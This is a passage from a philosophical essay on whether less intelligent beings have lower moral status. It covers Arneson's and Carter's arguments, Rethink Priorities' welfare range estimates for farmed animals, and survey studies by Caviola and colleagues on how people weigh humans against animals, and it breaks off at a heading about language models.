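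The family comparison explains special duties better than higher status, since a parent's own child has no higher status than a stranger's. Arneson makes a related objection to Robert Nozick's suggestion that the members of any species may favour their own. If this is only a permission, it cannot guarantee a disabled person equal treatment, because people would be free not to favour her. If it is a duty, it binds everyone, so a Martian who would rather save ten ordinary humans than one Martian with dementia would have to let the humans die.

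Setiya can say that being human gives people a reason to protect each other, and leave Martians to work out their own ethics. Bernard Williams defended siding with humans in a similar way. But a racist can also say that his group simply matters to him, and anyone who appeals to shared humanity needs to explain how their claim differs from his. Arneson doubts that anyone has done so, and he thinks a difference nobody can state plainly may turn out to be a prejudice.

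Relationships also don't follow species boundaries. Many people are closer to their dog than to any stranger, and some disabled people have no family. Martinič (2025), in *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status*, agrees with Kittay about disabled people but objects that her strategy wrongly excludes animals. Kittay's later work makes it less clear that her view excludes them. *A Reflection on Eva Kittay on Human Dignity* (Blog of the APA, 2022) quotes her as arguing for human dignity, "not for the claim that only humans have dignity".

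### Thresholds and Arneson's challenge

A threshold view deals with a different group, humans who can all reason but not equally well. Steinbock defends one that uses a minimum level of intelligence as the cut-off. John Rawls's version is the best known. In *A Theory of Justice*, he bases equality on two capacities, for having a conception of a good life and for having a sense of justice, and treats them as a range property. He illustrates this with a circle, in which all the points are equally inside even though some are nearer the centre.

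Arneson asks why differences in these capacities should stop mattering above the threshold. Rawls never says where the threshold falls, but suppose, with invented numbers, that we could score the capacities from 0 to 100 and that full status began at 40. A being that scored 39 would rank below one that scored 41, but the one that scored 41 would have the same status as a moral genius who scored 95. Arneson compares this to a theory on which tall is better than short and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height matters, someone who is seven feet tall should count for more still.

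Widening the threshold into a grey area of near-persons does not explain why the much larger difference between scores of 41 and 95 has no effect on moral status.

Another way to avoid the problem is to find a feature that does not come in degrees. Harry Frankfurt suggested that persons are beings with second-order volitions, which means that they want certain of their own desires to move them to act. A being either has such volitions or lacks them. But Arneson imagines a deer in heat that briefly wishes, without reflection or effect, that its desire to graze would go away. It would be odd to give that deer a higher moral status than the rest of the herd. The simplest all-or-nothing features seem too trivial to justify full moral status, while more significant abilities, such as choosing sensibly between goals, come in degrees.

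Ian Carter's *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) offers the most promising answer, defending Rawls's range property by appealing to what Carter calls opacity respect. Respecting someone as a person means treating her as opaque, dealing with her as the agent she presents to the world and not grading the abilities behind her choices. Once she clearly has the minimum abilities, looking further is disrespectful. A government that gave citizens more or less freedom according to how well they reasoned would insult even those who scored highly.

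Critics worried that this would forbid ordinary judgements of ability. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replies that individuals need only refrain from judging each other's most basic capacities as agents, while the state must also refrain from judging certain other capacities, so a teacher may still mark an algebra paper. Bennett, in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, also applies the idea to alteration, using it to argue that forcing treatments on offenders to change how their brains work fails to respect them.

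Carter's answer is better than Kagan's practical realism, which treats adults as equals only because people are bad at detecting the differences between them. A perfect test of rational agency would not undermine Carter's view, because he thinks it would be wrong to use the results. It is less clear that he has fully met Arneson's challenge. He explains why we should not look at differences above the threshold, but someone could agree and still suspect that those differences matter. He also has to explain why the duty not to look begins at that threshold.

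Opacity respect gives little help to people with radical cognitive disabilities, because their carers have to judge many times a day what they understand to look after them well. It also implies that a dog is not owed this kind of respect, but a unitarian could agree with that, since it does not show that a dog's pain counts for less.

### What an owner can still say

An owner who defends neutering by saying that dogs are less intelligent needs an account that ties moral status to intelligence. Accounts based on potential, species norms, modal personhood and thresholds all do this, but the first three do not support his premise as he stated it. He said that beings with less cognitive complexity have lower status, but a woman with a radical disability may have no more cognitive complexity than his dog. To rank her higher, he has to count abilities that she will have, that her species normally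 has or that she might have had. He must then defend counting them, and the objections to all three accounts are serious. A threshold based on actual capacities would not require him to count these other abilities, but it would put the woman and the dog on the same side of the threshold.

Setiya and Kittay separate moral status from intelligence. If the woman counts because she is human, or because of her place among other humans, her intelligence is irrelevant, and the dog's lack of intelligence cannot be what lowers its status. Setiya's view still ranks dogs below people, so an owner could adopt it, but he could no longer base the ranking on intelligence. Kittay's view gives him less support, because a duty of special care towards one's own kind does not by itself permit harm to others, just as loving one's own children does not permit hurting the neighbours' children.

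Arneson also raises the possibility that philosophers went wrong by looking only at cognition, and that we value people partly for their capacity for sympathy, friendship and love. That standard would favor DE, whose affection for his girlfriend did not depend on his IQ. It would also be a poor basis for ranking dogs far below humans.

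## Can the weight of different animals be measured?

A dog owner who stops ranking beings by intelligence can still say that his dog has less at stake than he does, perhaps because a dog cannot be as happy or as miserable as a person. A unitarian, who counts equal interests equally, could then agree that the dog's worst day matters less than the owner's, without giving the dog a lower status. The claim about how happy or miserable a dog can be is largely factual, and some researchers have tried to quantify claims like it.

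### Welfare ranges and cognition

A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst it can feel or fare at a given time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, ran a project from 2021 to 2023 to estimate this range for farmed animals. Its paper *The Welfare Range Table* gives the example of a pig, for which the best might be full health on a farm sanctuary and the worst a botched slaughter.

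An animal's capacity for welfare is its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. If an animal has half a human's range and lives 10 years while the human lives 80, the human has 16 times its capacity. The range alone is more useful for most decisions about suffering, since a year in a cage is no worse for an animal that would otherwise live 80 years than for one that would live 10.

Both measures cover only what is normal for the species. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, an earlier report for the same organisation, describes a hypothetical case in which engineers breed a pig whose pleasures are far greater than any creature has ever felt. That pig would have an enormous range, but it would not make an ordinary pig's comfort any more valuable.

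The effect of intelligence on an animal's welfare range depends on what welfare is. Hedonists think welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, so on their view intelligence matters only if it changes how strong those feelings can get or how long they last. John Stuart Mill was an unusual hedonist because he thought some pleasures were higher in quality and only humans had access to them, so he preferred a dissatisfied human's life to a satisfied pig's.

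Desire theorists measure welfare by how far a being gets what it wants. Human desires are more complicated than those of animals, and the philosopher Roger Crisp thinks they are more numerous too. But a honeybee might want to visit every flower in a meadow, and a praying mantis's desire to mate may be stronger than any desire a human has ever had. Counting satisfied desires is also misleading. Derek Parfit described an addict who satisfies a strong craving every few minutes and still has a worse life than someone with no addiction.

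The gap between humans and animals is probably widest on objective-list theories, which hold that things such as love, friendship, knowledge and wisdom are good for a being in themselves. An octopus lives alone and may never have a friend, and a frog will not become wise. The owner could use such a theory to argue that his dog has less to lose, but he would have to defend what is on the list, because humans drew it up with humans in mind.

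Rethink Priorities assumed hedonism. Its *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that a different theory of welfare would probably change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare on any plausible view.

Welfare ranges can be used to compare benefits to different species. Suppose a hen's range is a tenth of a human's. If a human can go from −50 to 50, the hen can go from −5 to 5. A caged hen might live at −2.5 and move to −1.25 when her farm gives up cages. Her gain of 1.25 is a fortieth of the 50 points between neutral and the best human state, so a year without cages for forty hens does as much good as giving one person a year of healthy life. Rethink Priorities uses these figures purely as an illustration, and they depend on the assumption that hens can feel as good as they can feel bad. A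 hen that could sink to −9 but rise only to 1 would have the same range. The same proportional improvement would then take her from −4.5 to −2.25, a gain of 2.25, which is nearly twice as much.

### How the project scored animals

Nobody can measure directly how intensely a hen feels, so the researchers looked for traits that plausibly go with intensity. They started from theories of why feelings evolved. Pain and pleasure may tell an animal what is good or bad for it, let it weigh unlike things such as hunger and fear, and help it learn. The researchers therefore chose more than 90 signs of complex thought, complex decisions and rich emotions to check in eleven farmed species. These include parental care and reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else.

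Reviewers then read the scientific literature and judged whether each species had each trait, on a scale from "likely no" to "likely yes", with "unknown" where they found nothing. Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* how the team turned these judgements into numbers. A "likely yes" became a probability picked at random between 0.75 and 1. The computer used that probability to decide whether the animal had the trait, and repeated the process 10,000 times to show how far the result could vary. Traits the team was confident about counted five times as much as the others. Unknown traits counted as absent.

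In each run, the program added up an animal's traits and compared the total with that of a human, who was assumed to have every trait on the list. There are many ways to make the comparison. If an animal has half the human total, a simple ratio gives it a range of 0.5, but a model that cubes both totals first gives it 0.125. The team could not tell which formula was right, so it gave eight models equal weight and added a ninth that used only the number of neurons.

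It also adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do. The evidence is how fast a light can flash before an animal sees it as steady, and the researchers gave a 28% chance that this matters.

Finally, they multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient. Duffy started from three researchers' 2019 estimates. She raised the probability if the animal showed more of the relevant behaviour than humans can produce unconsciously, and lowered it if the animal showed less. The median probabilities were 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens, 0.78 for octopuses, 0.42 for bees and 0.33 for carp and salmon.

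### The estimates

Rethink Priorities published these ranges, which set a human's range at 1 and already account for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
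| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The chicken's figure of 0.332 means roughly that a chicken's best and worst possible feelings are a third as intense as a human's, after allowing for the small chance that chickens feel nothing. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. The project did not cover dogs, but pigs are probably the nearest guide, and on these figures an owner who thinks his dog can barely suffer is likely to be wrong.

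The intervals are so wide that the medians support only rough conclusions. A pig's welfare range could be anywhere from a two-hundredth of a human's to slightly more than a human's. The intervals also understate the uncertainty because, as Duffy notes, they are calculated on the assumption that the project's methods are sound.

The team puts more trust in some broader judgements. If the animals are sentient and hedonism is true, it gives a 65% chance that the ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other. It gives a 70% chance that no vertebrate in the study has more than double the range of another. The table doesn't fit this second judgement well, since pigs score nine times as high as salmon, but the researchers suspect that fish score low mainly because few people have studied them. The 2019 estimates of sentience also did not include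 carp or salmon, so Duffy gave them the starting probability for crabs, which lowered their scores. Near certainty that fish feel pain would justify considerably higher figures for them, and would probably put salmon back above bees. The team itself found it implausible that bees ranked higher.

*Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024), the project's book, revised the estimates. The average fell from 0.48 to 0.44 for pigs and from 0.35 to 0.27 for octopuses. It rose from 0.33 to 0.40 for chickens, from 0.18 to 0.24 for carp and from 0.19 to 0.27 for shrimp. The book uses three models instead of nine. One of them, given a tenth of the weight, assigns every sentient animal the same welfare range as a human. The team had left that model out of its earlier estimates because critics could accuse the team of bias in favour of animals. The estimates for pigs and chickens were fairly stable, but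 the exact figure for shrimp is not reliable.

Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, still stands by the project's main conclusion, that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than the worst human ones. The method gives that conclusion some support, but there is no independent way to check its results. If a pig and a hen react differently to an injury, they may feel different amounts of pain, or they may feel the same amount and show it differently. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* argues that we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right without further assumptions about how similar the animals are.

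The scoring has biases in both directions. Treating unknown traits as absent lowers the estimates for little-studied species. Setting the human total as the maximum also lowers estimates, because an animal gets no credit for a trait that humans lack. But scientists rarely publish evidence that an animal lacks an ability. Rethink Priorities accepts that this may make its figures too high and would accept cutting them by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%. The scoring also treats most traits as either present or absent, so a hen that looks after her chicks gets the same credit for parental care as a human who raises a child for eighteen years.

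Some animal welfare scientists might object to putting welfare on a numerical scale. Their standard tools grade a problem from A to E without measuring how much worse an E is than a D. Fischer, in *Beyond ordinal scales*, concedes that a single number can hide the difference between brief agony and long, mild stress. He replies that governments already compare policies by adding up costs and benefits, and often leave animals out because nobody has put a number on their welfare. That is a good reason to produce rough estimates, though it does not make them more accurate.

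### Why not count neurons?

Counting neurons looks like a simpler method, but in a report for Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver found no convincing reason to think that neuron counts track how much an animal can feel. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so the method would count a human's welfare about 390 times as much as a chicken's. Its appeal is that neurons can be counted, and the counts roughly match many people's feeling that cows matter more than chickens and chickens more than insects.

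It is doubtful that more neurons make an animal more intelligent, or that intelligence makes its experiences count for more. How much a brain can process also depends on how its neurons connect, how far apart they are and how quickly they fire. Birds, for example, have small neurons packed into light heads. Greater intelligence also need not bring stronger feelings.

Studies of pain give mixed evidence on whether more neurons directly produce more consciousness. Some link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker region of the brain, while others link greater pain with less volume in related areas. Brain scanners cannot yet identify pain reliably in all conditions, and researchers who try to do so look at patterns of activity because they can learn little from the number of active neurons alone.

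Shriver's most sympathetic argument for weighing animals by neuron count is that some abilities need a minimum amount of processing, so an animal with more neurons probably meets more of these minimums. But neuron count is a poor guide, because bees have very few neurons, yet they play and can recognise by one sense an object they learned by another. It is better to test for the abilities directly.

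Shriver would still include neuron counts as one measure among several, and the project gave them a ninth of the weight. Including them hardly changed the medians but had a large effect on the low estimates. According to Duffy, the low estimate for pigs is 0.005 with neuron counts and 0.199 without them. So this very low figure for pigs comes almost entirely from a measure that the project's own researchers think is weak.

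### Does intelligence deepen suffering or dull it?

The high figures in the table also depend heavily on one disputed idea. In most of the models, an animal with more of the listed traits has a wider range. The "undiluted experience" model instead divides the signs of feeling by the signs of thinking, so a pig can score above 1. The theory is that an animal that cannot put its pain in perspective feels it at full strength.

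Akhtar (2012) argues in *Animal Pain and Welfare* that the same injury may be worse for an animal without much sense of itself or of time than for a person. People in pain can remember feeling well and expect to feel well again. They can also think about something else, or accept the pain for the sake of a later benefit, but such an animal can do none of this. Unlike a woman recovering from an operation, a dog that has just been spayed doesn't know why she is sore or when the soreness will stop.

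There is modest evidence for part of this. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* reports that people who are better at ignoring irrelevant information tend to be less sensitive to pain in experiments. More speculatively, it raises the possibility that less intelligent animals feel more pain from the same injury, because pain teaches animals what to avoid and slow learners may need a stronger lesson. But learning may depend more on how regularly pain follows a mistake than on how much it hurts.

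Many philosophers and biologists have thought the opposite. A man with terminal cancer suffers from the tumour and from knowing that it will kill him, while a mouse with cancer suffers only from the tumour. Expecting something stressful can make pain feel sharper, and people rate pain as more severe when they think it is unjust.

The animal welfare scientist James Yeates sensibly suggests that understanding a pain helps if the pain is predictable, controllable and temporary, and makes it worse if it is none of these. That would explain why a vaccination may be harder on a dog and a terminal illness harder on a person. It also means that intelligence has no single effect on suffering, so an owner cannot infer that surgery hurts his dog less just because the dog has a limited mind.

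Both sides may also be wrong to assume that animals live entirely in the present. In *Animals Suffer Too*, Rakover (2019) describes giving rats a strong shock in one box and then moving them to a second, where a weak shock slowly increased. The rats could escape only by returning to the first box, and they stayed until the new shock reached about 23% of the strength of the old one. Rakover concludes that they behaved rationally, since they accepted some pain to avoid the place they feared, but less than the original pain.

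The rats may have pictured a future shock, but a learned fear of the box would also explain their behaviour. Either way, they suffered fear as well as pain. Akhtar thinks that animals with only a basic sense of time may be the worst off, because they can dread a pain but can't take comfort in knowing that it will end. Many birds and mammals may be in that position.

These arguments are mostly about ordinary pains, but a welfare range depends on the extremes. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* accepts that intelligence can lessen many pains but argues that it still widens the range, because torture that is both physical and emotional can be worse than physical torture alone. The later report on intensity treats this as less certain, because some physical pain may be so intense that it crowds out everything else, and adding fear or humiliation would then make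 no difference. If so, humans can suffer in more ways than pigs can, but not much more intensely. Rethink Priorities thinks humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity.

Evolution gives some reason to doubt that simpler animals feel only faintly. If a bee's worst pain were barely noticeable, it is hard to see how it would make the bee avoid injury. Someone could reply that a faint pain is enough if the bee's other feelings are even fainter. But then a very weak feeling would have to motivate the bee very strongly, and in humans weak feelings normally motivate only weakly.

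### Counting the same capacity twice

Suppose that an animal has a 0.9 probability of being sentient and, if it is, a welfare range 0.3 times a human's. Its expected range is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A unitarian uses this figure as it is, but a believer in hierarchy may also multiply it by a status weight. If that weight is also 0.3, the result is 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.081. If a harm takes up the same share of the range of every being it affects, the unitarian will conclude that sparing four of these animals does more good than sparing one human, while the believer in hierarchy will require thirteen.

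Critics object that lowering the animal's status because its mind is simple counts the same shortcoming twice. If its simple mind is the reason it can gain and lose less, the 0.3 for its range already reflects that.

The objection is especially strong against anyone who starts from Rethink Priorities' estimates. The team allows that people who reject unitarianism could discount these estimates further. But many of the traits behind the estimates are cognitive, such as reversal learning and having a concept of oneself. Someone who takes the pig's 0.515 and then discounts it because pigs are less intelligent is counting much of the same evidence twice.

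Using a fact twice can be legitimate. A jeweller charges more per carat for a large diamond because large diamonds are rare as well as heavy. Duffy uses evidence about how an animal navigates to estimate both whether it is sentient and how wide its welfare range is. That is reasonable, because these are separate questions and the same behaviour may bear on both. A believer in hierarchy can reply that welfare range and status are also separate questions. The range depends on how much the animal can feel, while its status might depend on something else, such as whether it can reason about how to live.

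This reply avoids double counting, but it needs a reason why the ability to reason about one's life should make each unit of pain matter more. If the reason is that such a being has more to lose, that loss should be counted as part of its welfare. If the ability matters apart from its effect on welfare, the two weights are separate, but it is harder to see why the ability should affect how much a burn or a broken leg counts. Kagan's view has a further difficulty because it treats sentience as one of the features that raise status. An animal that feels less would then be discounted twice, once because its pains are smaller and again because feeling less lowers its status.

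*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* suggests that the practical difference between unitarians and their opponents may not be very deep, since both will usually rank a human life above a mouse's. Even if they agree on the order, a charity deciding whether to help four animals or one person also needs to know the size of the gap, and in this example the status weight makes it more than three times as large.

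## Do people and AI models favour the more intelligent?

People who rank animals below humans often give intelligence as the reason. Psychologists can test whether it is the real reason by asking people whether they would save a human or an animal described as at least as intelligent. Anyone who cared only about intelligence would stop favouring the human. Most people still favour the human, though by a smaller margin.

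### A human or a chimpanzee

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) ran six online studies on this question for *Humans first*. They recruited 2,217 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,919. Most of the rest had failed checks on attention or understanding.

In Study 1a, 250 people read about scientists studying how chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans solve puzzles. The less capable humans and chimpanzees acted on impulse, had no self-awareness and could not plan. The more capable ones had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and simple plans for the future. The researchers stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all could suffer equally. Participants then imagined that two of these individuals had a fatal disease and there was medicine for only one.

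Study 1b gave 253 people similar choices but with higher levels of intelligence. A human or chimpanzee could have the mind of an animal, the mind of an ordinary human, or a mind well above that. So that this would seem less outlandish, participants first read about real research on enhancing human cognition, which scientists might one day try on chimpanzees.

| Who could get the medicine | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
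|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a: human more capable | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Study 1a: both more capable | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Study 1a: both less capable | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Study 1a: chimpanzee more capable | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Study 1b: human more capable | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Study 1b: equally capable | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Study 1b: chimpanzee more capable | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

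In Study 1a, two-thirds of people saved a less capable human over a more capable chimpanzee, and only 13.6% did the reverse. In Study 1b, a smaller majority, 53.3%, chose the human, and 28.9% chose the chimpanzee. The 53.3% is too close to half to show that most Americans would choose the human, but those who did clearly outnumbered those who chose the chimpanzee.

Intelligence did have an effect. In Study 1b, the share who saved the human fell by 32 percentage points when the chimpanzee, rather than the human, was more capable. An owner who says that his dog matters less because it is less intelligent may therefore be describing part of his motive. But if he is like most of these participants, he would still put a person first even if the dog became more intelligent than the person.

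These answers count against Kagan's guess that most people who think they favour their own species really favour persons and those who could have been persons. A chimpanzee that thinks as well as an ordinary adult is a person in his sense, yet 70.0% chose to save the human when the two were equally capable. Kagan seems to be wrong about what most people believe, though he may still be right about how much such a chimpanzee should count.

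Some participants may have had other reasons for choosing the human. Humans usually live longer than chimpanzees, for instance, and a unitarian could save the human on that ground. Participants may also have doubted that the two minds were equal. The researchers tried to address this doubt in Study 1a by excluding 41 people who rated the chimpanzees as less capable than the humans they matched. Including them did not change the pattern.

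Participants also chose between members of the same species. In Study 1a, 48.0% favoured the more capable of two chimpanzees, but only 32.4% favoured the more capable of two humans. In Study 1b, the figures were 61.7% and 51.4%. Caviola and colleagues point out that applying an intelligence standard more strictly to animals than to humans is arguably itself speciesist.

About half of the people in Study 1b ranked humans by intelligence, which is striking because most people say that all humans are equal. But that figure averages over three choices, two of which involved a human with the mind of an animal, so we cannot tell from it how many would save a genius before an ordinary adult.

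### Beings from other planets

Cohen and Scanlon think that a human who cannot reason still has full moral status because humans normally can. Study 2 tested whether the public thinks this way. Its 559 participants compared humans with monkeys or with "Atlans", an imaginary extraterrestrial species. Some participants read that Atlans are normally as intelligent as humans, and others that Atlans normally have only basic minds. Each species had a few exceptional members. An Atlan with a basic mind was therefore severely disabled by the standards of its species under the first description, but normal under the second.

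If people judged individuals by the norm for their species, the disabled Atlan would have fared better. The study found no detectable difference. Across four dilemmas, 55.1% put humans before Atlans when the species was intelligent, and 60.2% when it was not. With fewer than 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a weak effect, but not one strong enough to explain why people rank humans so far above animals. The researchers also checked only that participants remembered what a typical Atlan was like, so some may have misunderstood the exceptions.

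Participants put humans before monkeys much more often (85.3%) than before either kind of Atlan. To find out why, the researchers ran Study 4 with 249 participants. People rated typical monkeys and typical Atlans about equally on their minds and their similarity to humans, but were much more inclined to call a monkey an animal. Of those who had to choose whom to help, 81.8% put a human before a monkey and 63.3% put a human before an Atlan.

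Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people are biased against animals regardless of what they think about animals' minds. They present this as exploratory, because people may find a brilliant monkey harder to imagine than a brilliant alien.

Study 4 also asked some participants whether they would harm a monkey or an Atlan if that were the only way to help a human. Only 57% would harm the monkey, and 35.1% the Atlan. The harm and rescue questions are not perfectly parallel, since refusing to harm means doing nothing, while both options in a rescue involve helping someone. Still, the drop is large, and it matters for the argument from lower status because someone can choose to save a person before a dog without agreeing that they may injure the dog for a person's benefit.

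### Loyalty or superiority?

People might favour humans because they think everyone should look after their own kind. Caviola and colleagues call this species-relativism and compare it to parents putting their own children first while expecting other parents to do the same. Or people might think humans are more valuable no matter who is choosing, which the researchers call pro-human species-absolutism. Both views imply that a human rescuer should favour humans, so the researchers changed the rescuer's species.

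In Study 3a, 394 people read that an accident had trapped some chimpanzees and some cognitively impaired humans of similar ability in a laboratory. A rescuer could bring food to only one group. When participants had to pick, 79% said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. When they could also say both choices were equally right, they leaned towards the humans if the rescuer was human, but were neutral on average if the rescuer was a chimpanzee.

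In Study 3b, 214 participants judged rescues involving beings who were all as intelligent as ordinary humans. When a human rescuer had to choose between a human and an Atlan, 55.8% said to save the human and 43.2% said to flip a coin. When the rescuer was an Atlan, 40.1% said to save the Atlan, 46.3% said to flip a coin and 13.6% said to save the human.

Loyalty to one's own species seems to explain most of the preference for humans in this study, with a smaller contribution from the belief that humans matter more. Few participants told the Atlan to save the human, as they would have if they believed only in human superiority. But fewer told the Atlan to favour its own kind than told the human to, which loyalty alone would not explain. Participants were almost entirely impartial when their own species was not involved. Asked what a human should do when choosing between an Atlan and a member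 of a second alien species, 95.2% said to flip a coin. The researchers had expected religious people to be more likely to treat humans as superior, but found no sign of it.

The public might therefore be less troubled than Arneson was by his Martian, who lets ten humans die to save one of its own kind. Participants in Study 3b were not given that choice, but two in five were willing to let an alien abandon a human for one of its own. They could have accepted this without giving the human a lower moral status, just as people can be loyal to humans and still think that animals count fully.

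### Children care less about species

Adults have had a long time to learn the customs of their society, so several of the same researchers compared them with children. In an earlier study by Wilks and colleagues, most children aged five to nine chose to save ten dogs over one human, while most adults chose the human even over a hundred dogs. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) examined whether children care less about species or less about intelligence than adults do. They tested 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain, with all the children aged six to ten.

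The participants heard or read a story in which magical snow had long ago made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less so. All could feel pain and emotion equally. Two boats were sinking, and each participant could save one boat or say "can't decide". In the table, −1 would mean that everyone saved the person, and 1 would mean that everyone saved the monkey.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
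|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Children were much less inclined than adults to favour a person over an equally intelligent monkey, and in both countries they preferred the monkey that was smarter than any person. So they care less about species, and they may also care somewhat less about intelligence, though the evidence for that is mixed. American children showed no preference between a smart person and a less smart one, but Spanish children favoured the smart person about as strongly as Spanish adults did.

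In this study, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues found no clear difference between how much intelligence mattered among monkeys and among humans. This also weakens one of the 2022 results, and they describe the earlier evidence for such a difference as weak. I therefore put little weight on the claim that people apply an intelligence standard more strictly to animals.

Spanish adults tended to save five less smart people over one smart person, so numbers could outweigh intelligence. They split fairly evenly between one smart person and five less smart monkeys, which is surprising because most adults in the earlier study put one human before a hundred dogs. Perhaps a story about clever monkeys makes people give all monkeys more weight. If so, a survey's background story can change people's answers a good deal.

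The age difference fits the view, open to a critic of speciesism, that children see clearly what society later teaches them to ignore, but it fits the view that children have not yet learned why humans matter more as well. Children may also be more inclined to treat any two options as equal, and the researchers questioned the American children over video calls while the American adults filled in a form.

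### How much harm people will allow

Rescue choices show whom people put first, but not how strongly they think a being is protected against harm. Many philosophers believe in side constraints, which are limits on what may be done to a being even when breaking them would do more good. Robert Nozick considered, without fully accepting, the idea that such constraints protect only people, while animals may be sacrificed whenever this does more good overall. He called it "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2021) ran ten studies with 4,662 participants to test whether the public agrees.

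In the main dilemma, a virus would kill 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect and kill ten healthy individuals of the same species, who would otherwise have lived. In the first study, 905 people each rated doing this to one of six species, from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

| Species | Average rating | Said it was never right, however many it saved |
|---|---|---|
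| Humans | 2.85 | 65% |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% |

Few people treated animals as Nozick's slogan suggests. At least a quarter would never allow the killing, even of pigs, and the average ratings were far from 7. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues conclude that people apply constraints to animals too, but weaker ones, and that the constraints weaken as people value a being less.

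Intelligence poorly predicted how well each animal was protected. Chimpanzees were hardly better protected than squirrels. Pigs were significantly less protected than dogs, although the two are similarly intelligent, and the obvious difference is that Americans eat pigs.

A later study in the series compared humans, animals and objects. People thought owning a pig was about as acceptable as owning a chair, rating these at 5.76 and 6.47 out of 7, against 1.43 for owning a human. But they thought it rather wrong to kill a pig just because one strongly wanted to. Many pet owners probably also consider a dog property without believing that they may do as they like with it.

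The researchers also tested whether such attitudes affect behaviour. They told 200 Oxford students about a planned medical experiment that would cause pain, but no lasting harm, to 50 young pigs or 50 human infants and would help thousands of others of the same kind. The students could support a campaign against it by writing arguments or donating part of their £3 payment. When the experiment used infants, 38% wrote arguments, compared with 19% when it used pigs. The average donation was 52p for infants and 21p for pigs. The experiment and the campaign were invented, but the students did not know this when they gave up their time and money.

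Some of the other studies separated species from mental capacity. People thought it more acceptable to kill ten chimpanzees to save a hundred than to kill ten severely impaired humans to save a hundred, even though they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent. They also protected human patients in a permanent vegetative state more strongly than puppies, although the patients could feel nothing and participants said they would find harming the puppies more unpleasant.

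Intelligence had a modest effect when the species was an imaginary one, the Atlans, and only its described capacities varied. Killing ten Atlans to save a hundred was rated about 4.4 if they had basic minds and about 3.9 if they had advanced ones. That half-point gap is much smaller than the two-point gap between humans and pigs in the first study. Oddly, it made no difference whether the Atlans could feel pain. The researchers suspect this was because the description mentioned pain and emotions but left open whether the Atlans were conscious.

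### Denying minds to food animals

An owner may think animals are unintelligent because of how people use them. According to Caviola and colleagues, a 2012 study by Bastian and colleagues showed that people attribute less of a mind to animals that humans eat than to other animals. Other researchers found that people are more ready to deny that an animal can suffer if it counts as food than if it is a pet. The usual explanation is that these beliefs ease the discomfort of loving some animals and eating others.

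Some results from the studies of harm fit the idea that people adjust their view of a mind to suit the status they already give it. In the vaccine study, people with more speciesist attitudes thought that animals would suffer less. In the comparison of chimpanzees with impaired patients, the more speciesist participants rated the patients' intelligence higher, although the scenario described the patients as less intelligent than the chimpanzees. These are correlations, so they don't show which belief came first.

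That gives some empirical support to Ouyang and Sebo, who argued that people's intuitions about animals are biased. A dog's owner should therefore be suspicious of his own estimate of how little the dog understands or feels, especially when a low estimate would excuse something he wants to do.

### Can surveys tell us what is right?

Majority opinion in these studies cannot settle how much animals count. If it could, Singer's comparison with racism would fail wherever most people were racists. But philosophers often support their theories by claiming that people already accept them, and surveys can test that claim. Cohen may still be right about species norms, but he cannot say that ordinary people have these norms in mind when they put humans first.

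Surveys can also show that a stated reason is not the real one. If someone says that chimpanzees count for less because they are less intelligent, but then saves a human over a more intelligent chimpanzee, he must be relying on something else. He can look for a better reason or change his mind. Caviola and colleagues go further and conclude that prejudice explains part of the priority people give to humans. That conclusion requires both data and the moral premise that merely being human is not a good reason for priority. Setiya and Williams reject that premise, and the six studies do not refute them.

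Nearly all these answers concern imaginary choices, and people may have given the answer they thought sounded best. Almost all the participants were also from the United States and Spain.

### The same questions for language models

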